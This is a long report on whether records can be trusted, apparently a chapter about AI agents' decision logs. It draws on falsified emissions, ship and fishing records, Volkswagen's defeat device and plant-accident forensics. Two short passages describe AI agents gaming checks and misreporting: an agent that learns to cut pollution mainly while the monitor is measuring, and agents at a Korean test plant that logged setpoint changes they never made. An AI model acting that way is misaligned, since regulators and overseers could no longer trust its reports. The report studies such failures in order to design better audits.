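| Correct | 15.0% | 4.0 ppm | 4.0 ppm |
| Nitrogen oxide analyser 0.5 ppm low | 15.0% | 3.5 ppm | 3.5 ppm |
| Oxygen analyser also 0.5 points low | 14.5% | 3.5 ppm | 3.2 ppm |
| Oxygen error increased to 0.7 points | 14.3% | 3.5 ppm | 3.1 ppm |

The plant's 2020 permit sets a limit of 3.5 ppm, though the limit in force at the time may have been different. By the 2020 limit, the first row is a violation and the last two are well below it. With the original pair of errors, the plant could have emitted up to 4.3 ppm, 23% over that limit, without the monitor reading above 3.5 ppm.

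If the oxygen analyser had shown 13.5% when the true figure was 15%, a nitrogen oxide reading of 2.4 ppm would have become 1.9 ppm, even if the nitrogen oxide analyser was accurate. The prosecutors did not allege an oxygen error that large, although they gave no figures for the further adjustments in late 2010.

A log of the instruments' settings would have been far more useful than hashes and anchoring, which would only have preserved the false number. For each adjustment, the log would need the reading before, the reading after and the known value of the sample gas. Staff were allowed to adjust an analyser only towards the known value, so a computer could have checked every entry and flagged the first false setting. Outsiders did not routinely get this information. The rule reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Quarterly reports* requires plants to submit hourly data but, from 2009 at least, excluded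 descriptions of adjustments and corrective action from the electronic report.

Even without the settings, a decision log might have contained a clue. When Paterson restored the correct values before an audit, a reading of 3.5 ppm would have jumped to the true value of 4.3 ppm within minutes. If the turbine's load and the ammonia flow had not changed, the plant's operation could not easily explain the jump. An auditor with both the readings and the commands could look for such changes just before and after each inspection.

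Berkshire's staff falsified a record of the pollution. The same tampering would do more harm at a plant where an AI agent uses the analysers to set the ammonia flow, because the agent would act on the false readings. At the hypothetical plant in the ammonia example, each kilogram of ammonia per hour removes 0.72 ppm, so an agent that held the reported value at 3.5 ppm would inject about 1.1 kg/h too little. The plant would emit 4.3 ppm while every entry in the agent's log showed it meeting its target.

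### How the scheme came to light, and what it cost

Wood Group, whose employees had altered the analysers, led the effort to report the tampering to state and federal regulators, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office in *Western Massachusetts Power Plant Owner and Management Companies Agree to Plead* (2016). By then the readings had passed two annual audits and more than two years of daily tests.

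Criminal investigators looking into the tampering discovered a second fraud, in which PPMS had caused staff to tell the grid operator that the plant was available when it was under repair. Utility Dive cites a report that the federal energy regulator's enforcement order also followed a tip. In March 2009 a new plant manager, who worked for the contractor, objected to these false reports and kept notes of the conversations, which an emissions monitor would not have recorded. The notes were some of the best evidence of intent. They record that the general manager proposed telling the grid operator a "white lie" about trouble starting the unit.

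Under the Clean Air Act, it is a crime to knowingly tamper with a required monitor, and a separate crime to make false statements in a required report, so prosecutors did not have to calculate how much extra pollution left the stack. They charged both companies with tampering on four dates, filing false electronic reports for the last two quarters of 2010, and conspiracy.

Both companies pleaded guilty in May 2016, and a judge sentenced them in March 2017, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in *Western Massachusetts Power Plant Owner and Management Companies Sentenced for Tampering*. The owner paid $2.75 million in criminal fines and PPMS paid $500,000. Together they paid $1 million towards replacing polluting wood stoves and agreed to pay the energy regulator about $3 million over the false availability claims. Wood Group's successor, EthosEnergy, settled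 a civil case for $1.3 million without admitting the allegations. The state put the total at $8.5 million.

The individuals received much lighter sentences. Paterson got one year of probation. Baker got 30 months and, according to the Associated Press (2017), a $5,000 fine. Prosecutors cited the contractor's cooperation when they settled its case without criminal charges.

### A ship's meter and its record book

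In ship cases, investigators can often compare two records of the same event. Oily water collects in a large ship's bilges, the lowest part of the hull. US regulations that implement an international treaty allow a tanker to pump this water into the sea only if it contains less than 15 ppm of oil and has passed through a separator with an oil content meter. The meter samples the water and should sound an alarm and stop the discharge if there is too much oil. An engineer must also enter every discharge in an oil record book and sign the entry.

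On 11 March 2019, US Coast Guard officers inspected the tanker *Evridiki* in Delaware Bay, as the appeals judge Fuentes (2021) describes in *United States v. Nikolaos Vastardis*. The chief engineer, Nikolaos Vastardis, ran the separator for them. The meter showed 0 ppm, and Vastardis gave two thumbs up. One of the officers, Aaron Studie, noticed that a valve supplying the meter was closed. Opening it did not change the reading. Studie then traced the pipe by hand, found a second valve hidden behind the machine and had it opened too. The reading jumped to at least 40 ppm and the alarm sounded.

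Studie then examined the meter's memory chip, which had recorded a steady 0 to 2 ppm for all the recent discharges. Filtered bilge water should give readings that fluctuate between about 3 and 10 ppm, while a steady reading near zero suggests fresh water. With the sample pipe closed, the meter had been testing fresh water trapped inside it while the bilge water went overboard. Vastardis had signed entries in the record book stating that those discharges were properly filtered and monitored.

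Both records indicated that the oil was below 15 ppm, so a computer that compared the chip with the legal limit would have found nothing wrong. The officer could tell that the stored data contradicted the book only from knowing what real bilge water looks like and having just watched the trick stop working. The Berkshire scheme would be harder to spot this way, because a reading that is always 0.5 ppm too low still rises and falls with the real pollution, whereas a reading of trapped fresh water does not.

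A fuller analysis of the chip showed that the separator had run 16 times since 2018, for a total of 55.5 hours. According to the record book, Vastardis ran at least ten of those operations and discharged more than 62,000 gallons, about 235,000 litres. The chip also helped to expose a forged calibration certificate, as the U.S. Department of Justice explains in *Oil Tanker Owner and Operator Sentenced for Obstructing Justice*. The stored data indicated that the meter was switched off on the date of the supposed calibration.

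A jury convicted Vastardis on all four counts. The sentence was a $7,500 fine and three years of probation. The ship's owner and operator were convicted too, and a judge fined them $3 million in total.

On appeal, Vastardis argued that the United States could not prosecute over entries made on the high seas. Fuentes agreed that an American court could not convict a foreign engineer for crimes in international waters, but upheld the convictions because the inaccurate records were present in American waters. The duty to keep accurate records therefore let prosecutors bring a case that they could not have brought over the discharges. A similar duty for AI logs could help when pollution crosses a border. The neighbouring country may find it hard to prosecute a plant for the pollution, but might be able to prosecute over a false log lodged with its own regulator.

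Between September 2024 and January 2025, senior engineers on the *MSC Samira III* were still running fresh water through the oil content monitor so that they could pump out oily water, according to The Maritime Executive's *MSC Shipmanagement and HK Shipowner Plead Guilty in MARPOL Case*. On other occasions the crew bypassed the separator and discharged oily waste through the sewage tank. The crew of the *Swift Winchester* also discharged oily waste through the sewage tank. That ship's operator pleaded guilty in August 2025 and was fined $2 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. V. Ships Norway, A.S*.

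A meter on the separator cannot detect oil that leaves through a different pipe, even if the meter's memory is well protected. To find such discharges, investigators need a witness or a measurement of everything that enters and leaves the tanks. American law encourages witnesses to come forward by allowing a court to award up to half of the fine under the ship-pollution statute to a person whose information leads to a conviction. In one case, a crew member of the *Gannet Bulker* reported an illegal discharge to the Coast Guard through social media, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Eagle Ship Management, LLC, et al*.

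### Volkswagen: when the software makes the decision

At Berkshire and on the *Evridiki*, people interfered with a measuring instrument. Volkswagen's diesel cars are closer to the problem of AI control, because software controlled how thoroughly they cleaned their exhaust. It was conventional software following rules that engineers had written, but its decisions left no record that an owner or inspector would normally see.

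Regulators tested new models in a laboratory, running the car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. In its September 2015 notice of violation, the EPA stated that Volkswagen's software recognised these tests from signals such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test, but on the road it switched to settings that made them less effective, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level.

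Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by using portable instruments to measure cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Their 2014 report for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, showed that two Volkswagen models far exceeded the limit. The company first blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and carried out a recall. California's regulator kept testing, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. In 2017 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

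The laboratory instruments worked correctly, but they were measuring a car programmed to pass the test. Berkshire's audits were also accurate for the analysers as tested, which somebody had reset the day before. Both companies could recognise the test conditions, so unannounced tests in normal use are a much better check.

A decision log that recorded the active settings and the inputs that selected them would have revealed the switching immediately. But Volkswagen wrote the software, and a company that designs a secret mode is unlikely to design a log that records it. Even if a law required these entries, a dishonest manufacturer could falsify them. Only an independent measurement, such as the university's road tests, would show that the recorded settings did not match the exhaust.

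A learned model may contain no secret rule for inspectors to find. If a company rewards an agent for low readings on one instrument, the agent could learn to limit pollution mainly when that instrument is taking readings, even if nobody intended it. Inspectors would then have to compare its decisions under test conditions with its decisions on ordinary days, which requires a log of both.

### Has anyone used an AI agent's own log?

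The records in all these cases came from analysers, meters, books and people. It is unclear whether, as of 2026, any regulator or prosecutor has brought a pollution case that relies on an AI agent's own log. Few agents directly control plants, so there have been few opportunities for such a case.

The older cases suggest how a first prosecution over an AI agent's log might work. The charges at Berkshire depended on a law that required the monitor and the reports. If a company keeps an agent's log voluntarily, altering an entry breaks no such law. A prosecutor in the United States might still use the general federal statute against falsifying records to obstruct an investigation, which also covers records the law doesn't require. One of Vastardis's convictions was under that statute. The prosecutor would have to prove intent, which would be easier against a manager who edited a log than against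 a company whose agent failed to write an entry.

The simplest way to close this gap would be to require the log in the plant's permit. The permit could name the agent, list the fields to record and require the company to keep the log for as long as it keeps its emissions data. The regulator could then compare each logged command with the stack monitor's reading for the same hour. A false entry could count as a false record under the law that applied at Berkshire.

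## How often are environmental records falsified, and what reduces it?

Cases like Berkshire show how people falsify records but not how often, because prosecutors learn only of schemes somebody exposes. To estimate the frequency, researchers need a second measurement of the same thing from a source the record's owner cannot influence. They have done this for pollution audits, city air monitors, power plants and fishing boats. None of these studies involved an AI system; the records came from people or conventional instruments.

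### When the polluter pays the auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to hire an outside auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strip a dishonest auditor of its licence. Even so, plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300 (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). That is less than the measurements cost, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

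The researchers ran a two-year trial with the regulator, covering all 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit these audits. For a random half of the plants, they changed the system in four ways. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee ranged from about $700 to $1,050, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched these back-checks.

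Near the end of the trial, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. This table compares the two sets of readings for particulates (dust and soot) in those plants' chimneys:

| Particulate reading | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |

Across all pollutants, 56% of the back-check readings met the limit, compared with about 85% of the readings auditors reported. The 29-percentage-point difference is the best estimate of how often auditors falsely reported that a plant complied. Pollution varies from day to day, so a single mismatch does not prove that a report was false. But mismatches caused by this variation would favour the plant about as often as they hurt it, and most of the mismatches favoured the plant.

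The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. Auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the trial.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants themselves. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the improvement, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. This fits the way the regulator behaved. It kept its harshest penalties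 for extreme violations, but in the year before the trial it cut off power or water at least once at about one plant in ten. The 0.21 estimate depends on a few very dirty plants, and it shrinks to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests the money mattered, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, because back-checks do little if a plant can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, and random assignment does little if the fee does not cover the measurements. Roughly three in ten plants sent in no report each year, and the new rules had no clear effect on them, although some had closed or claimed to be exempt.

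### Taking people out of the reporting

China instead switched its city air monitoring to stations that report automatically, because local officials had handled the readings and had reason to want them low. Cities switched on different days. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) used these dates to make 654 separate comparisons of reported PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) just before and just after the switch.

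Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately after automatic monitoring began and stayed higher. If the automatic readings are correct, the earlier figures were on average about 26% too low. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, so the false figures had probably led people to take fewer precautions than they would have taken with accurate ones.

A sudden jump on the day of the switch is hard to attribute to the weather or the economy, because neither follows the installation schedule. But a new instrument can read higher than an old one without any cheating, so some of the 35% may reflect the equipment. The study also covers the air over whole cities and measures changes in reported figures, so it does not show that automation made the air cleaner.

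Gujarat's regulator tested automatic, continuous monitors at factories by ordering plants to install them in three phases, in random order. In the online appendix to *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2024) compare early and late plants using 796 samples that inspectors took by hand at 197 plants. Particulate levels averaged 143 milligrams per cubic metre, and installing a monitor changed them by less than half a milligram.

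The study's conclusion that monitors alone had no effect is slightly too strong. In its other calculation, which measures proportional changes, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 13%, so a moderate effect is still possible. But there is good reason to expect little change, because the law allowed the regulator to punish a plant only on the basis of samples taken in person. A bad reading from the new monitor could prompt an inspection but could not by itself lead to a penalty.

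The same team then tested a permit market based on the readings. From 2019 to 2021, 318 coal-burning plants in and around Surat had orders to install continuous monitors, and 162 of them, chosen at random, joined the market. Each market plant needed a permit for every kilogram of particulates it emitted, and could trade permits with other plants. If a plant had too few permits, the regulator took a fine of twice the maximum permit price from a deposit the plant had already paid. The other 156 plants stayed under the old inspections. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025) estimate that the market plants emitted 20% to 30% less than the others.

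Automation alone cannot explain the difference, since both groups were supposed to have monitors. The market plants also faced automatic penalties, and the overall cap turned out to be stricter than the old rules. The result does not show whether plants reported honestly, because the emissions figures come from monitors at the plants, and only the market plants saved money when their readings were low. Each device had to pass a calibration test, but that does not rule out tampering, since the analysers at Berkshire had to pass one too.

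Missing data complicate the result. Like the American rules for power plants, the market assumed higher emissions for longer gaps. A chimney with almost no data for a week was counted as emitting 8.08 kilograms an hour, more than twice the average plant's rate before the trial. When the researchers fill each plant's gaps with its own average, the market plants' emissions come out about 25% lower. When they use the market's punitive values for the market plants and averages for the others, the difference disappears. The first estimate is more believable because the punitive values are deliberately too high, but the size of the benefit still depends partly on what is assumed about the unmeasured hours.

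More regulators may soon face the same problem. According to *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*, Gujarat is setting up a second emissions market in Ahmedabad, and neighbouring Maharashtra is developing one for sulphur dioxide.

### Comparing power plants with a satellite

*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the hourly monitor data that 256 coal-fired plants in four provinces had to publish with readings from a NASA satellite, which no plant could tamper with. From July 2014, existing coal-fired plants in China had to meet lower limits on sulphur dioxide. The limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most regions, and to 50 in the most polluted and populous ones.

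The satellite measures all the sulphur dioxide in the air beneath it, so it cannot pick out one chimney in an industrial district. For the comparison, the researchers used 35 fairly isolated plants, each with at least half of the power-plant capacity within 35 kilometres. They allowed for the season and, in the satellite data, for the weather. These are the estimated falls after the deadline:

| Region | New limit | Fall in plants' monitor readings | Fall in satellite readings |
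|---|---|---|---|
| Less polluted | 200 mg/m³ | 32.5% | 20.8% |
| Most polluted and populous | 50 mg/m³ | 51% | About zero |

The percentages are logarithmic changes, which overstate large falls. The 51% corresponds to a real drop of about 40%.

The two columns do not have to match exactly, because the satellite also detects gas from homes, factories and other plants. In the less polluted regions, satellite readings fell about two-thirds as much as monitor readings, which is plausible. In the regions with the strictest limit, the satellite should have detected at least part of a 40% cut at the chimney, but it did not. The results were much the same for the largest plants alone.

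This is good evidence that something was wrong with the monitor data where the rules were toughest, but it does not identify which plants falsified their readings or prove that any did. The sample is small, and a modest fall could still produce an estimate near zero. Also, the monitors measure the concentration of gas in the exhaust, while the satellite responds to the total amount, which can stay the same if a plant with cleaner exhaust runs for longer.

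Universal cheating is unlikely, because many plants published evidence of their own violations. In the strict regions, the share of hours in which the plants' own monitors showed compliance with the limit fell from 100% to about 50% after the deadline, according to the same paper.

### Cameras on fishing boats

Fishing logbooks, like decision logs, describe actions that may leave no trace by the time anyone checks. A crew that throws back a dead turtle, for example, returns to port with no physical evidence of the catch.

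In July 2015, Australia's fisheries regulator began to require cameras on many boats in several fisheries. Analysts on land aimed to review 10% of the hauls from each boat, compare the footage with the logbook and send the crew feedback. Emery, Noriega and colleagues (2019), in *Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers*, compared the first two years with the six years before. They kept only boats that had fished in all eight years, 28 in a tuna fishery off the east coast and 16 in a gillnet fishery in the south. In the tuna fishery, crews reported the following for every 1,000 hooks:

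| Logbook entry | Before cameras | With cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Target fish kept | 19.3 | 19.7 |
| Target fish thrown back | 0.70 | 1.37 |
| Unwanted species thrown back | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| Contacts with sea turtles | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Contacts with seabirds | 0.0006 | 0.0054 |

All of these changes except the one in fish kept were statistically significant. In the gillnet fishery, reported contacts with dolphins rose elevenfold and contacts with seals and sea lions twelvefold, though reports of seabirds and sharks did not change significantly.

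The first row, for kept fish, makes the study persuasive. Someone already checked these fish when the boat landed, so crews had little to gain by misreporting them, and the cameras made no clear difference. The large increases were in entries that nobody on land could verify. If there had been more fish in the sea, the kept catch should have risen too.

However, it was not a randomised trial, and turtle or seabird numbers can change for reasons unrelated to the fish. Some of the earlier omissions were probably not deliberate. Emery and colleagues cite research finding that crews under-reported blue shark catches because they were too busy to write them down. Whether an omission was deliberate matters much more to a prosecutor than to a scientist estimating how many turtles died.

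A similar pattern appeared in New Zealand when it introduced cameras. Recorded contacts with albatrosses more than tripled, and the volume of discarded fish rose by 46% (RNZ, 2024). The head of the industry group Seafood New Zealand called the increase "not unexpected" and attributed it to people getting used to a new system.

### Which remedy did each study test?

Automating the record, paying the checker independently, and comparing the record with an outside measurement prevent different kinds of cheating, though people who propose a trustworthy log often treat them as interchangeable. The studies test these remedies in different combinations.

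| Study | Remedies involved | Effect it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditors | Independent pay and assignment, with outside back-checks | Joint effect on honesty and pollution |
| Chinese city monitors | Automation | Change in reported pollution |
| Gujarat monitors alone | Automation, with no new penalties | Change in actual pollution |
| Surat market | Automation in both groups | Effect of penalties and trading |
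| Chinese power plants | Automation throughout, with a satellite comparison afterwards | Mismatch between two records |
| Australian fishing boats | Cameras, sampled review and feedback | Joint effect on reporting, without randomisation |

Automation helps most when somebody could otherwise change a number between the instrument and the report, as in the Chinese cities. It helps much less when the company controls the instrument, as at Berkshire, where the readings were false even though the reporting was automatic.

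Paying auditors independently removes a reason to lie, but they also need evidence to check. In Gujarat, they could take their own samples. None of these studies tests independent pay without back-checks, so the new payment system may not account for all of the 80% improvement.

An outside measurement can expose a false record, whoever wrote it. It may also deter people from falsifying records, depending on whether they know about it and expect consequences. The satellite study doesn't test deterrence, because the researchers made the comparison after the plants had published their data. The fishing study provides better evidence on deterrence, because crews knew that analysts might watch any haul.

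### What carries over to AI decision logs

A company that runs an AI agent has much the same reasons to falsify its records as the plants in these studies, because an honest entry may lead to a fine, a shutdown or a lawsuit. But the percentages in these studies, such as the 29-point rate of false compliance among Gujarat's auditors in 2010, can't be used to estimate the share of false entries in a refinery's computer log.

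Of these measures, automation can improve decision logs the least, because software already writes most of them. The main exception is an agent that compiles its own account, like those at the Korean test plant that reported setpoint changes they had never made. Moving the recorder outside the agent would be the equivalent of China's switch to automatic stations. Gujarat's trial of monitors without penalties suggests that requiring a decision log may change very little if a regulator cannot use it as evidence.

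If a plant operator or vendor chooses and pays the firm that certifies its log, that firm has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat did. A regulator could instead collect a fee from every plant that uses an AI agent, assign auditors at random and have a second team repeat some of their work. This would cost more than letting each company hire its own auditor, but the audits that companies bought that way in Gujarat were often worthless.

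Outside measurement is the hardest remedy to apply to decision logs, because a satellite can observe pollution but not a decision. Some fields in a log, such as valve positions and stack readings, do record physical facts that an auditor can check. In the ammonia example, an auditor could also compare the logged flow with the plant's deliveries. A flow of 30 kilograms an hour uses 21.6 tonnes in a 30-day month, while 24 kilograms an hour uses 17.3 tonnes. If the log shows the higher flow but the invoices and tank levels support the lower one, at least one of these records is wrong.

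The agent's proposal, the result of the safety check and the operator's approval have no independent record to check them against. In this they resemble the turtle entries in the fishing logbooks, and the Australian evidence suggests that false or missing entries are most likely in such fields. The closest equivalent to a camera would be a second recorder, outside the company's control, that copies all traffic between the agent and the control system. An auditor could then compare a random sample of this traffic with the log. The auditor could also check a proposal by rerunning the logged inputs on a separately stored copy of the model, but a matching output proves little if the company has falsified those inputs too.

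In Gujarat, a cluster of readings just below the limit was a sign of fabrication, but the same test could mislead an auditor of AI. An agent that minimises cost while obeying a limit will often aim just below it, as the cooling agent of Luo and colleagues might when saving energy. Duflo and colleagues considered the same innocent explanation for their plants, and needed the back-checks to rule it out. A cluster in an agent's log is therefore a reason to look at other measurements, but is not enough to show fabrication.

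Random checks can also fail to catch the falsification that matters most. On a fishing boat, a crew that hides something in 20 hauls has an 88% chance that at least one of them is in a 10% sample. An agent that decides every 30 seconds makes over a million decisions a year. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 of them at random and can recognise every false entry:

| False entries in the year | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
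|---|---|
| 10,512 (1% of the log) | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | About 9% |
| 1 | About 0.1% |

Random sampling would therefore expose a company that routinely falsifies its log, but would almost certainly miss one that changes a single calibration note after something goes wrong. To find that change, an auditor should also examine every hour in which emissions approached the limit, an alarm sounded or data went missing. The company should not know beforehand which ordinary hours the auditor will add, because advance notice let Berkshire pass its audits.

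## How have plant control records been used after industrial failures?

After an explosion or a large spill, investigators already know which hours to examine. Unlike the prosecutors at Berkshire, they mainly want to know why the equipment failed, and the records often have not been falsified. *Use of Distributed Control System (DCS) Data in Forensic Investigations* (Traubert, 2019) describes how computers let one or two people in a central room run processes spread over acres of land. Because the commands pass through those computers, the computers can also record them. In the accidents at Monaca, in Michigan and in the Gulf of Mexico, people gave the commands and the equipment was conventional, but these cases show how much investigators can learn from a machine's own record.

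### Six minutes at Shell's Monaca plant

Shell's complex in Monaca, Pennsylvania, heats ethane in seven furnaces to make ethylene, a raw material for plastics. On 4 June 2025, Furnace 5 exploded. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates the causes of chemical accidents, released its final report on 16 September 2026 (CSB, *Shell Polymers Furnace Explosion and Fire*, 2026).

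The furnaces produce a carbon residue called coke, which collects in a large vertical pipe, the coke trap. Shell had decided that spring to clean all seven traps for the first time since the plant opened in 2022. *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026) reports that to clean the trap at Furnace 5, workers closed two motor-operated valves in series on the line between the furnace and a quench tower downstream. Four other furnaces were producing flammable gas at the time. With either valve shut, that gas could not flow back from the tower into Furnace 5, where pilot flames were burning.

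When the cleaning was finished, a process control engineer who had never done the job before went to open the valve on the tower side. *Eleven Safeguards, One Wrong Valve, and a $95 Million Explosion at Shell* (2026), from Bureaucracy Times, a blog with no named author, gives the most detailed account of what happened on the screen. Three valves shared one screen, and their labels differed only in the last digit (511, 512 and 513). The furnace-side valve was near the top and the tower-side valve near the bottom. When the engineer entered the safety system's debug mode, the screen refreshed and jumped back to the top.

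The table continues the sequence from there. Summaries of the CSB's report do not give the source of every fact, so the second and third columns show where such evidence would normally come from.

| What happened | What a control system can record | What people have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer enters debug mode and the screen jumps | The change of mode | Whether the engineer noticed the jump |
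| About 14:15: the engineer opens the furnace-side valve by mistake | The command, the valve's label and the time | Which valve the engineer meant to open |
| An alarm reports the moving valve, and operators acknowledge it | The alarm and the acknowledgement | That they took it for the valve they expected |
| The tower-side valve opens too | The command and both valve positions | Why nobody realised that the other valve was open |
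| Gas flows back and ignites at 14:21 | Pressures, temperatures and flows | What people nearby saw and heard |

WPXI's *Federal investigators release final report on explosion, fire at Shell Polymers Monaca* (2026) describes the engineer as opening both valves simultaneously, which could suggest a single click. In the longer account, however, the valves opened one after the other and were then both open at the same time.

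The order of the commands matters for anyone designing a log. The first command was a mistake, but it was harmless while the tower-side valve stayed shut. The second was the one the engineer had been asked to give, and it completed the path for the gas. A reviewer would have had to compare commands with the plan to catch the first and look for dangerous effects to catch the second. A reader can make sense of either command only if its log entry records the position of the other valve at that moment.

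More than 600 pounds of gas collected in the furnace, according to *Inadequate safety and training led to 2025 blast at Shell's ethane cracker* (Frazier, 2026). This took six minutes at most, so gas entered at an average of at least 100 pounds (45 kilograms) a minute, leaving little time to correct the problem. The explosion ruptured a furnace wall and caused an estimated $95 million of damage. Fifteen employees had to evacuate and rescuers freed a contractor from a lift beside the furnace, but nobody was injured.

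### Two alarms, one of them silent

The alarm at Monaca worked as designed and sounded when the wrong valve began to move. The operators acknowledged it but misunderstood it, because they knew that somebody was opening a valve and were expecting an alarm with an almost identical description. In an alarm log that holds only the label, the time and the acknowledgement, this looks like a correct response. Recording the task under way and the valve the plan called for would have allowed software to compare the two valve labels, perhaps 511 and 513, before anyone dismissed the alarm.

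Shell had also counted on a second alarm, for high methane. Its hazard analysis had identified gas flowing back into the furnace as potentially fatal, and listed the operators' response to that alarm as a safeguard. According to Bureaucracy Times, the alarm was suppressed on the day. A log that records only events may have no entry for a suppressed alarm, because the alarm never sounds. The log needs to record the suppression itself, who ordered it, and the date it ends. B's proposed rule for agents, to log every state that somebody may later need to reason about, would cover this.

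The time of the explosion is slightly uncertain. The report puts it at 14:21, as gHale gives it, while the CSB's web page and the *Emergency Response Incident Report* from PA DEP, Pennsylvania's environmental regulator, both say "approximately" 14:19. The two-minute difference is a third of the interval between the wrong command and the fire. An investigator who took the command time from one clock and the explosion time from another could calculate that interval as four minutes instead of six.

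### Suppose an AI agent had sent the command

If Shell had assigned an AI agent to reopen the valves using the engineer's login, the control system would still have recorded that the furnace-side valve received an open command at about 14:15, but it would have attributed the command to the engineer.

If the agent had moved a valve through an engineer's account, the engineer would truthfully tell investigators that they hadn't touched it. An engineer who had clicked on the wrong valve and wanted to hide it would say the same thing. If the agent could also acknowledge alarms through an operator's account, investigators couldn't tell whether a person had seen the warning. Giving the agent a separate identity, as CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend, would settle both questions.

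If investigators mistook an AI agent's action for an engineer's, they could also choose the wrong remedy. The CSB's findings, as gHale summarises them, include unclear labels and the lack of a confirmation step on the screen. Clearer labels would help engineers but might not help an agent that receives valve names as text rather than from a screen. Such an agent could still confuse valves 511 and 513, perhaps because of its instructions, an outdated list of valves or the model itself. If the model was the cause, other plants running the same version would need a warning that day.

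A separate identity shows only who acted. In the human case, investigators could learn from the engineer which valve was intended. For an agent, the log would have to contain the task it received, the valves and positions as it read them, and its proposal. This could be better evidence than an interview in one respect. If the recorder stored "open the tower-side valve" before the command went out, investigators would not have to rely on what someone remembered after a furnace explosion.

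### A small fine and a long list of causes

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, issued three citations. According to Bureaucracy Times, they concerned weaknesses in the hazard analysis, too little attention to human factors, and a lack of clear procedures for returning the valves to normal operation. The proposed penalty, which Marcellus Drilling News' *Shell Cracker Blast* (2026) also reports, was $26,480, or about 0.03% of the estimated damage.

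The citations followed a wrong click, but they concern how Shell prepared for the job. The CSB examined the causes in much more depth. It found that Shell had relied on 11 safeguards, all of which depended on people knowing and following its policies. Shell had done essentially the same operation 19 times without an explosion. The company that licensed the furnace technology had supplied engineered protections against backflow, but Shell had not set them up for use while both valves were closed. The hazard-analysis team had judged that adding engineered controls would be out of proportion to the reduction in risk.

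That judgement could not have appeared in any control-system record of those six minutes. It was in the paperwork from years of decisions by people who were probably not near the furnace that afternoon. Shell has since changed the logic so that the tower-side valve can't open if somebody has mistakenly opened the furnace-side valve. This change is more useful than any log because it prevents the accident.

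The CSB had no power to punish Shell. It describes itself as neither an enforcement nor a regulatory body in a standard notice that appears, for example, in CSB (2022), a report on Kuraray America. Federal law also keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. It can only make recommendations, and it asked Shell to look for other potentially fatal scenarios that the plant was controlling by procedure alone. People may speak more openly to such a body than to a regulator that can fine them, which helps when investigators need someone to explain what they misunderstood.

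### Seventeen hours of alarms in Michigan

On 25 July 2010, at 17:58, the Canadian pipeline company Enbridge's Line 6B burst in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan. Its control-room staff had most of a day to respond, while the operators at Monaca had only minutes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major pipeline accidents in the United States, described the events in its 2012 report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release*.

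The pipeline broke during the last stages of a planned shutdown, so the staff in Edmonton, Alberta, were expecting the pressure to fall. The leak-detection software, which compares the oil entering a line with the oil leaving it, raised alarms. But a pocket of vapour in the pipe, known as column separation, can cause the same imbalance. The staff attributed the alarms to column separation, and an analyst who specialised in the leak-detection system agreed.

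They restarted the line twice the next morning, apparently to fill the supposed vapour pocket. The two restarts pumped out about 683,000 gallons, or 81% of the roughly 843,000 gallons (3.2 million litres) that escaped, after the first alarms had sounded. Enbridge learned of the spill at 11:17, more than 17 hours after the rupture, when an employee of a local gas utility telephoned. Residents had been calling the emergency services about the smell since the previous evening.

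The NTSB could reconstruct this from two kinds of record. The control system logged pressures, alarms, starts and stops, while recorded telephone calls captured some of the staff's explanations as they formed them. The control system's records alone were enough to test Enbridge's rule that staff could run the line for no more than ten minutes when they could not resolve a suspected column separation. The times of the alarms and pump commands show that they ran it for longer. Nian and colleagues would call this sort of rule checkable because it sets a time limit that can be compared with recorded times.

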